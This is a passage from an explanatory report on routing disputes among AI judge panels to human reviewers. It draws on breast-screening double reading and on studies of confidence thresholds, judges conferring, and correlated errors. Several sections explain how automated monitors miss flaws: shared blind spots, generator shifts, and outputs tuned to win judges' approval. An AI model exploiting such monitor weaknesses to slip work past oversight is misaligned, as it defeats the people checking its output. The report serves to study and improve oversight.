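By the same calculation, reading unanimous approvals isn't worth the time if their error rate is 0.02%, but that rate assumes the evaluators' errors are independent. If the 8,404 unanimous approvals included the 100 undetectable flaws from the earlier example, the error rate would be 1.2%, and reading them all would be worthwhile if each missed flaw caused more than about $830 in harm.

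### Ranking the splits for 500 reviews

When the budget can't cover every case worth reviewing, reviewers should start with the cases where a review prevents the most harm for its cost. The last case the budget covers then sets the effective threshold, which is higher than c / H.

An operator could start with the most suspicious plans, those with two objections. Reviewers would then read all 147 of these and 353 of the plans with one objection. The table compares this approach with two alternatives.

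| How the 500 reviews are chosen | Flawed plans kept out | Sound plans saved | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| two objections first | 5.0 | 69.8 | $12,900 |
| splits drawn at random | 6.4 | 23.4 | $13,800 |
| one objection only | 7.1 | 0 | $14,300 |

Reviewing the most suspicious plans first does worse than choosing plans at random. Reviewers would find about 82 flawed plans that way, compared with seven if they read only plans with one objection. But the majority vote had already rejected 77 of the 82, so finding those 77 would not change any decisions.

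Reviewers should start with the plans that have two objections if discarding a sound plan costs more than about $60, or 3% of the harm from accepting a flawed one. A count of flaws found leaves out the cost of discarding sound plans, so it's a poor way to choose the review order or judge a review team.

The 1,346 plans with one objection all have the same estimated chance of being flawed, so choosing which 500 to read requires information beyond the votes. A plan that changes live patient records should come before one that changes a test copy, and objections from a judge with a history of false alarms should count for less.

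Reviews that take different amounts of time should be ranked by harm prevented per minute, although this ranking can miss the best choice. Suppose a reviewer has an hour and can spend either 40 minutes on a case where review prevents $480 of harm, or 30 minutes on each of two cases where it prevents $330 each. The first case prevents more harm per minute, but choosing it leaves 20 minutes unused, while the other two fill the hour and prevent $660 of harm together. Computer scientists call this kind of choice the knapsack problem. With hundreds of short reviews, the ranking usually comes close to the best choice.

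### Ranking by what a review can change

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add another factor to the ranking, which is how easily a reviewer can correct the error. Their score for each answer is

risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost.

A wrong number scores high on repairability if the right one is in the cited table. A claim that overstates a study's scope scores low, because a reviewer may see that it goes too far without knowing how to correct it.

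A test of the score used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. The budget allowed 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 wrong answers unread. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. But the risk ranking sent reviewers only about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while the review-value ranking sent them about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

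The gain came from favouring errors that were easy to fix. In one run, the review-value queue included nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the overstated claims, and overall it left more of the severe errors unread. Park and colleagues chose the repairability value for each type of error themselves instead of measuring what reviewers could fix. When they randomly changed those values by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, their ranking still performed better 84% of the time.

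In the study, only corrections earn credit. But a reviewer can prevent harm by blocking a harmful plan without knowing how to fix the plan. When the decision is simply to accept or reject, repairability should therefore count for less, and the reviewer's ability to recognise the flaw matters more.

### Discarding candidates without review

Discarding a disputed candidate is sometimes cheaper than having someone read it. In the worked example, discarding is cheaper if a sound plan costs less than about $10 to replace. The operator could then reject every plan with at least one objection. The pipeline would accept only 1.6 flawed plans and use no reviewer time, but it would throw away 1,398 sound ones. Replacing those at $40 each would cost about $56,000, while having reviewers read every disputed plan would cost about $15,000.

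*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a minority veto, which rejects an item when a set number of judges mark it invalid, even if most accept it. Fourteen language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so a majority vote rarely rejects anything. The best results came from rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges marked it invalid.

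Each rule was judged by how well it estimated the share of a generator's feedback that was valid. Across six generators with human labels, the largest error was 2.8% for the veto and 4.8% for majority voting. Repairing missing and badly formatted verdicts had reduced the majority-voting figure from 14.8% but hardly affected the veto. An operator using any disagreement rule has to decide how to count a missing verdict.

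The veto can estimate the share of valid feedback closely and still misjudge individual items. It caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, about the average in the study, the veto would reject 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones, and let 52 invalid ones through. It would put the valid share at 93.5%, only one point above the true 92.5%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

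Sending the 65 rejected items to a person would save the 42 valid ones, but nobody would review the 52 that passed. The four-vote threshold also came from the same labelled data that produced the results, so another task may need a different one.

### Choosing which judges to call

The panel of judges can change from case to case. Zhu and colleagues start with no judges and keep adding the one that most improves predictions on a labelled set, stopping when no remaining judge would reduce the squared error by more than 0.005. Some judges are specialists that help only with certain cases, and the signal that triggers a specialist must be available before it is called. Disagreement among the judges already called can be one such signal.

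On programs that pass their public tests but may fail hidden ones, this policy reached 99.0% accuracy using the equivalent of 1.5 language-model calls per case. Averaging all the judges reached 96.2% using the equivalent of 6.1 calls. A more sophisticated way of combining all the judges had a slightly lower squared error than the policy but used the equivalent of four times as many calls.

Agreement is weaker evidence when judges are called only as needed. Suppose the clinic calls two judges first, and the third only if they disagree. The majority verdict is always the same as with three, because two matching votes already settle it, and the number of calls falls from 30,000 to about 21,000. But the first two judges both approve eight flawed plans, and the third would have objected to 6.4 of them. Without the third judge's vote, a disagreement rule doesn't send those plans to human review.

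On a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Zhu and colleagues' method stopped after one judge, which was slightly more accurate than all seven combined (62.6% against 61.9%). However, disagreement can't be measured with a single judge. An operator who trims the panel to save money therefore needs to check how well disagreement among the remaining judges reveals errors, as well as how accurate their combined verdict is. Dropping redundant judges does little to weaken error detection, because they barely raise the effective number of judges.

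### Escalating on one judge's confidence

The guarantee that Jung and colleagues offer, a chosen rate of agreement with people, depends on how they set the confidence threshold. For a single judge, the procedure works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred cases (usually 500 in their tests) with human verdicts, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
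3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for the small sample.
4. Lower the threshold in steps, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the error rate the user will tolerate.

The third step provides the safety margin. Suppose the user wants an error rate of at most 10% and a 90% chance that the guarantee holds. If 200 cases lie above a threshold and the judge is wrong on 10 of them, the upper limit on the error rate is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. With 16 errors, the threshold fails because the upper limit is about 11%, even though the observed rate is 8%.

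The full method uses several models in turn and leaves a case undecided if none of them is confident enough. The table shows how many cases the models decided in tests with GPT-4-turbo as the strongest judge. The settings allowed the method to miss its target in up to 10% of runs.

| Data | Target agreement with people | Decided by the models | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
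| Chatbot conversations (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Mixed chatbot tasks (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

If people reviewed the undecided cases, they would have to read 37% to 57% of the total, much more than the 15% in the worked example. Many of those cases would also be hard for people. On ChatArena, an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on cases the models decided, but only about 82% did on cases the models left undecided.

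The confidence score measures disagreement. Jung and colleagues prompt the same model up to five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the probabilities it gives. This average is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on one data set, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. When the examples had random labels, the gap was only 0.113, so most of the benefit probably came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

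The guarantee covers average agreement, which can be a weak standard when flaws are rare. A judge that approved all 10,000 plans would agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time and let through all 200 flawed ones. The clinic would need a separate guarantee for approved plans, with a much lower error rate.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version with newer models. JEV judged which of two responses was better, and pairs on which its confidence was below 0.9 were sent to GPT-6 Astra. They set the threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it to 1,610 others. The 31.5% of pairs sent to GPT-6 Astra contained 85% of JEV's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

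That threshold suited some data much better than other data. JEV escalated 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of fairly ordinary comparisons, and 65% of those from JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points of accuracy on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labels from the workload it will be used on, plus a safety margin like Jung and colleagues'. In their simulations, the margin reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to 5%.

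The procedure was then run live on 570 pairs from two new sources, where JEV alone scored 76.1%. It set stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 and escalated 74% of pairs, matching GPT-6 Astra's 90.2% accuracy at about three quarters of the cost. When the first judge is weak, a well-chosen threshold preserves accuracy by escalating most pairs, which gives up most of the savings.

No confidence threshold helps if confidence is unrelated to correctness. JEV and two language models did little better than chance at spotting false statements in free-form responses when they had no source to check against, yet their average confidence was above 90%. JEV's confidence was about the same whether its verdict was right or wrong.

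Li and colleagues escalate to another model, which limits what escalation can correct. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the items where JEV was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Their data used human ratings on detailed criteria, many of them subjective, which may be why the models added less than on JudgeBench. In both studies, the clearest benefit was lower cost.

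### When the generator changes

Jung and colleagues assume in their proof that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The upper limit depends on this assumption because it requires the error rate above the threshold to be the same for both. A new generator can change the error rate even if the judge and the threshold stay the same.

Li and colleagues' results show how a threshold can miss its error target after the generator changes. When the better of two answers was also the more elaborately written, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the pairs it judged with confidence of at least 0.9. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, the error rate was 7.9%. If 80% of the accepted pairs used for calibration are of the first kind and 20% are of the second, the overall error rate is 2.8%, below a 5% target. If a new generator writes its bad answers more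 elaborately and the proportions are reversed, the error rate rises to 6.6%. JEV's confidence scores would be as high as before, so the operator could not detect the increase from its output.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar generators by calibrating it on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from another. At the 85% target, the share of cases the judge models decided fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but 91.0% of runs still met the target. This is encouraging for routine changes of model, but the chatbots hadn't been optimised to win the judges' approval, which would have made the test much harder.

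Thresholds on disagreement have the same weakness, since the number of disputes barely changes when the share of flawed plans does. If a better generator reduced that share from 2% to 0.2%, the three judges would still split over about 1,430 plans, nearly all of them false alarms. Only 0.14% of plans with one objection would be flawed, and a $10 review of one would prevent less than $3 of harm on average. If a worse generator raised the share to 6%, 4.3% of plans with one objection would be flawed, and reviewing them would be worth three times as much as it is at 2%.

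An automated judge's scores can also change between model versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions and found that the average score shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 anchor essays with both versions reliably detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Anchors are old outputs, so they can't show whether the generator has changed. To detect a change, people have to check a fresh sample of what the panel now accepts, and confirming a low error rate takes a large sample. To be 90% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 approved plans is flawed, reviewers would have to read about 2,300 of them and find no flaws. At ten minutes each, that would take about 380 hours, longer than reading every split in the worked example, and reviewers would have to repeat the check for the next generator.

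## What human reviewers do with disputed cases

The calculations so far mostly assume that reviewers find every flaw and never reject a sound plan. Real reviewers make mistakes, and some disputes have no right answer. How much a review can achieve depends first on why the judges disagreed.

### Three causes of a split panel

Suppose two judges approve the clinic's plan for moving its appointment records and the third rejects it.

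The third judge may have made a mistake. It flagged the plan for deleting the old records before anyone has checked the new ones, but that check is in step four. A reviewer who reads the plan can settle this in a few minutes, and another reviewer would almost certainly reach the same verdict. Escalation works best on disputes like this, because the verdict settles the case and identifies a fault in a judge.

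Sometimes the judges disagree because they lack information. For example, the plan may rely on a nightly backup when nothing the panel received shows whether the clinic makes one. One judge evaluates the plan as if the backup exists, and another as if it doesn't. The reviewer can't settle this by rereading the plan and has to ask the clinic. If the review form offers only "approve" and "reject", a busy reviewer will guess, and anyone who later consults the record will mistake the guess for a finding. The form should also let the reviewer hold a plan until someone answers a specific question.

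People who know all the facts may still disagree. The clinic could move everything in one night and risk a chaotic morning, or move a little each day and have staff check two systems for a fortnight. A reviewer can choose between these, and someone with the authority can make that choice a rule for the judges to apply to later plans. But more review won't reveal a right answer, so it matters who decides. The clinic's manager has a better claim to decide than a contractor hired to check plans.

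Human reviewers may have information that the automated evaluators lack, as happens in breast screening. In many programmes, two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately, and if they disagree, arbitrators decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google AI system in place of the second reader, using past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. The arbitrators could look at images from a woman's previous screening, which the AI system does not analyse. In cases involving the AI where these images existed, the arbitrators reported that the images changed their decision 60% of the time. Much of the arbitrators' contribution may therefore have come from better information rather than better judgement. If an operator can give the automated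 evaluators the same information, some disputes will not arise.

### What the reviewer sees

Arbitrators in that study worked in pairs. They always looked at the current and previous images first, then at the first reader's written opinion and the boxes that the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas, without its numerical scores. This order gave them a chance to form their own view, although Warren and colleagues didn't test whether a different order would have changed the verdicts.

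Showing a reviewer the judges' votes and reasons saves time, because the reviewer can go straight to the disputed step. But the reviewer may adopt a judge's view instead of checking it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem. The title refers to people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Participants knew that the AI model they were checking was usually, but not always, right.

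In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% against 69%), but it made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

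In the second experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those with the suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answer was right. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers from rising.

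Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. This group was small and not chosen at random, so the comparison can't show that seeing the answer did harm, but seeing it doesn't seem to have helped much.

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants knew little about, so expert reviewers should do better. Participants also saw a single model's answer, whereas a reviewer of a split panel has at least one objection to consider. That is closer to reading arguments for both sides, which helped when the model was wrong. This is a good reason to show the reviewer the dissenting judge's full argument, not just the two-to-one vote.

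Reviewers also respond to where an opinion comes from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms of 220 women that an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. These second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They were sometimes too sceptical of the AI, and dismissed 13 cancers it had correctly marked.

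Missed cancers were harder to correct. In 52 readings, the first reader had overlooked a cancer, and the second reader found it in only 20 of them. The existing marks may have drawn attention to the wrong places, or these cancers may have been hard to see.

The reviewer could reasonably read the plan and write down a provisional verdict before seeing the judges' votes and the best argument on each side. None of these experiments tested that whole sequence, but it would at least let the operator see how often the judges' opinions change a reviewer's mind and whether those changes improve the verdict.

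### Letting the models look for the source of their dispute

In Norway's national screening programme, two radiologists discuss a disputed scan and consult a third only if they can't agree, as Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a similar discussion between AI models. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The procedure has four steps:

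1. Each model gives its answer and its argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step of reasoning on which they differ.
3. Each states how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five rounds. A weaker model then reads the discussion and decides.

The weaker model stands in for a human reviewer who knows less than the systems under review. The table compares its average accuracy under different procedures, and the last row shows the accuracy it would have had if it had always trusted the better of the two strong models.

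| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| weaker model alone | 19.6% |
| debate, in which each strong model must defend its first answer | 49.2% |
| separate arguments from both strong models | 57.0% |
| search for the crux | 62.1% |
| always trust the better strong model | 64.6% |

With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, searching for the crux raised accuracy by 21 points over debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it raised accuracy by only four points, and separate arguments worked better than both. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger models to make the final decision, debate did slightly better than searching for the crux.

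The two strong models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the weaker model, which made the final decision, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. When the model that was wrong persuaded the one that was right, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the weaker model almost always accepted the wrong answer.

If an operator let judges confer before counting their votes, nearly every dispute would disappear, and a disagreement rule would send almost nothing to a person. On questions like these, the judges' shared answer would be wrong more than a third of the time. It is safer to apply the escalation rule to the judges' original votes and let them confer afterwards, so that the reviewer receives a specific question, such as whether the clinic makes nightly backups. Jiang and colleagues had no human reviewers, and only about a dozen of their disputes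 remained open at the end, so it isn't known how much a clearly stated point of disagreement would help a person.

### Recording the verdict

A bare "approve" or "reject" does little to explain why a reviewer overruled a judge. The arbitrators in the London study scored each breast from 1 to 5, drew a box around any area they wanted examined, and noted whether the previous images had changed their decision and whether they were satisfied with the AI's assessment. A reviewer of plans could similarly record the disputed step, the evidence that settled the dispute, and which of the three causes seemed to be behind it.

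When informed people disagree, even a careful record of one reviewer's verdict can mislead. Researchers often ask several people and take the median instead, but this can hide the disagreement. Suppose six people rate something 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The median is 3, which none of them gave. A judge that answers 3 is counted as right, while one that answers 4 is counted as wrong, even though half the people gave that rating.

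He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked at how common such disputes are in three sets of ratings used to test AI judges of software. One set covers 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six agreed on only 8.5% of the ratings for description and 21% of those for explanation. On almost half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Carelessness may explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it, because people want different amounts of detail from a commit message.

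Pooling human ratings also makes the AI judge look better than it is. He and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the explanations that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4 because a median averages out personal quirks, which makes it easier to match than another individual's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

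They found a similar illusion in ratings of code summaries. GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform human raters on the most disputed summaries, but when a human rater took its place, that person also appeared to outperform the others. Selecting cases because certain raters disagree on them makes those raters look unreliable compared with anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

An operator should keep each reviewer's verdict separately and have two people read some of the disputed cases without seeing each other's answers. If the two often disagree on the same kind of question, more verdicts won't settle it, and somebody needs to write a policy. Retraining the automated evaluators on a single reviewer's answers would teach them that person's preferences as if they were facts.

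### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Adding an AI judge can reduce total human work and still increase the number of disputes that people have to settle. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall, the number rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), found that ordinary readings fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

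Long queues are a problem if they make reviewers less careful. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 plans, reviewers catch 90% of the flaws in the plans they read when they read 500, but only 60% when they read around 1,500. These rates are invented for illustration. Suppose also that reviewers never reject a sound plan, and that a majority vote of the judges decides any disputed plan the reviewers don't read. The last column includes the 1.6 flawed plans that all three judges approve.

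| Disputed plans that reviewers read | Flaws they catch | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 20.8 |
| 500 drawn at random | 28.9 | 17.6 |
| 500 with one objection | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| all 1,346 with one objection | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| all 1,490 | 57.6 | 40.0 |

Using a low threshold to send every split to reviewers catches twice as many flaws as using a stricter one to send 500 at random, but it also lets through almost twice as many flawed plans as using no reviewers. The majority vote would have rejected the 77 flawed plans that drew two objections, but overloaded reviewers miss the flaw in 40% of them and approve about 31.

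Reviewers who read every split must catch more than 80% of the flaws to accept fewer flawed plans than the majority vote does. They rescue 70 sound plans that the majority would have discarded. At the values used earlier ($40 for a sound plan and $2,000 for a flawed one), those plans are worth about $2,800, while the 19 additional flawed plans would cost about $38,000.

Plans with one objection, by contrast, already have majority approval, so if a reviewer misses a flaw, the result is no worse than without the review. Even tired reviewers can only help, as long as they don't start rejecting sound plans. Reviewing all 1,346 of these plans instead of 500 catches about five more flaws, which is worth $10,200 and costs an extra $8,460. That is barely worthwhile, and it would stop being so if reviewers' accuracy fell much further.

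So an operator with a growing queue should make majority rejections harder to overturn before trying to reduce the number of unread plans. One way is to require a second reviewer's agreement before reinstating a plan with two objections.

### What later diagnoses reveal about double reading

Unlike most organisations, breast screening programmes often find out whether a reviewer's verdict was right, because women return for another scan after two or three years and some are diagnosed with cancer in the meantime. Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screening. Two radiologists had independently scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5, and any score of 2 or more led to a discussion.

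The radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women, or 7.4%. After discussion they recalled 8,810 of them and found 697 cancers, 23% of all those that the screening detected. If the programme had recalled only women whom both radiologists flagged, it would have missed all 697. Still, it took about 51 discussions to find each cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes a much smaller sample from one unit in Northern Ireland, where 815 disputed scans led to 312 recalls and 40 cancers, one for every 20 discussions. Most disputes in screening are false alarms, as in the worked example.

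The Norwegian radiologists dismissed the other 27,008 disputed cases. Of these women, 97 received a cancer diagnosis before their next screening and 243 at that screening, for a total of 340 (1.3%). Not all of these were necessarily reviewers' errors, because some of the cancers were probably not visible yet and some may have been in a different place from the feature under discussion. Earlier research suggests that 20–25% of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, are visible on the previous mammogram when someone looks again.

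Even so, women whose scans the radiologists had discussed and then cleared had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whose scans had raised no concern, so the original disagreement was still a warning sign. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening these women again after one year instead of two. Operators of review pipelines could likewise keep a closer watch on plans that reviewers approved after a dispute.

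The AI study in London had a longer follow-up and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that no reader had flagged, so its detection rates look low. After arbitration, a human reader paired with AI did about as well as two human readers, detecting 49.2% of the cancers compared with 48.0% and correctly clearing 96.8% of healthy women compared with 96.5%. The arbitrators rightly overruled the AI on 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it.

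This study used old scans, so its verdicts affected nobody's care. The strongest evidence from actual screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,934 Swedish women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

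But MASAI did not test a disagreement rule. The AI estimated each scan's risk, assigned the scan to one radiologist or two, and highlighted suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every scan, whereas a pipeline that escalates only disputes leaves most of its output unread. The UK's EDITH trial of AI-assisted screening has no results yet; the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* announces that the trial will begin recruiting patients.

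Of 911 interval cancers in Norway, 735 were in women whose scans both radiologists had passed. Better arbitration could not have found these cancers, because the scans never went to arbitration. Another 117 were in women whose scans the radiologists had discussed and dismissed. Their risk was higher, at 3.9 per 1,000 compared with 1.7, but there were 14 times as many women whose scans both radiologists had passed.

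Another reader with different weaknesses can catch some of the cases that other readers miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans above a set AI risk score went to the radiologists' discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. In the London study, replacing the second human reader with AI raised the share of interval cancers that at least one reader flagged from 15.4% to 32.4%. But the arbitrators dismissed most of these, and only 8.8% of interval cancers led to a recall, compared with 5.9% with two human readers.

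## What unanimous approval is worth when evaluators share errors

In the worked example, only 1.6 of the 8,404 plans that all three judges approve are flawed, if a judge is no more likely to miss a flaw when the others have missed it. But AI models learn from much of the same text and often fail on the same things. Even a modest overlap in their failures makes unanimous approval much weaker evidence that a plan is sound.

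### A blind spot in the worked example

Suppose that no judge can see 10% of the flaws, perhaps because those plans rely on a database feature that changed after all the models were trained. Each judge still catches 80% of the flawed plans overall and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The votes on the 200 flawed plans now work out as follows:

1. The invisible flaw affects 20 plans, and all three judges approve them.
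2. Each judge still catches 160 flawed plans, which must all be among the other 180. Its catch rate on those is 160/180, or 8/9, and its miss rate is 1/9.
3. If the judges' errors on the 180 are independent, all three miss the flaw in 180 × (1/9)³ = 0.2 plans and all three catch it in 180 × (8/9)³ = 126.4. They split over the remaining 53.3.
4. The 20 invisible flaws and the 0.2 others make 20.2 flawed plans with unanimous approval.

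| Votes on the 200 flawed plans | Independent errors | 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| all approve | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| split | 96.0 | 53.3 |
| all reject | 102.4 | 126.4 |

Each judge is as accurate as before, so an operator who tested them separately on labelled plans would measure the same 80% and 5% in both cases. But the pipeline now accepts more than twelve times as many flawed plans unread, and the reviewers, who read every plan that splits the judges, see 43 fewer flaws.

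The reviewers' results would even look encouraging, because the share of disputed plans that are flawed falls from 6.4% to 3.7%, as it might if the generator had improved. If the evaluators' errors were independent, reviewers would get the same number of flawed plans, 53, from a generator that produced about 111 flawed plans instead of 200.

The value of an approval is how much it raises the odds that a plan is sound, which start at 49 to 1. A judge approves 95% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, so one approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Three independent approvals multiply them by 4.75³, about 107, to roughly 5,250 to 1. When the judges share the blind spot, all three approve 85.7% of sound plans and 10.1% of flawed ones, so their unanimous approval multiplies the odds by only 8.5, to 415 to 1. Approvals from just two independent judges would multiply the odds by 22.6.

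The blind spot also changes which plans are worth reviewing. Without it, at the earlier values of $10 for a review and $2,000 for accepting a flawed plan, reviewing a plan with one objection prevented $28.53 of harm on average, 75 times as much as reviewing a unanimous approval. With it, only 5.9 of about 1,330 plans with one objection are flawed, so reviewing one prevents $8.90 of harm on average. Reviewing a unanimous approval prevents $4.81, up from $0.38. Both amounts are below the cost of a review, and the first is now less than twice the second.

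Adding judges doesn't help if they have the same blind spot. Ten judges would still approve the 20 plans, and their false alarms would split the panel over about 3,900 sound plans instead of 1,400. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses the general case, where a candidate must pass a series of checks and each flaw has its own probability of slipping past any one of them. Flaws that are almost certain to slip past each check limit the reliability of the whole series, however long it is.

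### The effective number of judges

One way to measure this loss is to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates this effective number of judges with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Correlation raises the variance of the average of k errors to (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

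In the blind-spot example, each judge misses 20% of the flaws. Any two judges both miss 11.1% of them, made up of the 10% that no judge can see and 1/81 of the rest. Two independent judges would both miss only 4%. The correlation φ is therefore (0.111 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.44, so on flawed plans the three judges are worth only 1.6 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

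Kohli measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones, while the first five would be worth 1.96.

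Repeated votes seem to have the same problem. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used panels of 16 votes to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Each panel was worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. All 31 verdicts that passed the paper's confidence filter came out the same in another run, but a rerun mostly reproduces the models' existing assumptions. The paper concludes that on new tests this consensus was reproducible but not evidence that the verdicts were correct.

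### Comparing a panel with independent voters

To assess a panel's accuracy, which the effective number doesn't directly give, Kohli used a benchmark based on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For example, nine such voters who are each right 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions would reach the right majority verdict 87% of the time.

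Kohli adapted this to judges of unequal skill and items of unequal difficulty. The method estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. It then simulates each judge's votes independently at those rates. The table compares the predictions with the panel's real accuracy on four tasks. MNLI is the main test, and SNLI is a similar one. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

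| Task | Effective judges, out of nine | Predicted if independent | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
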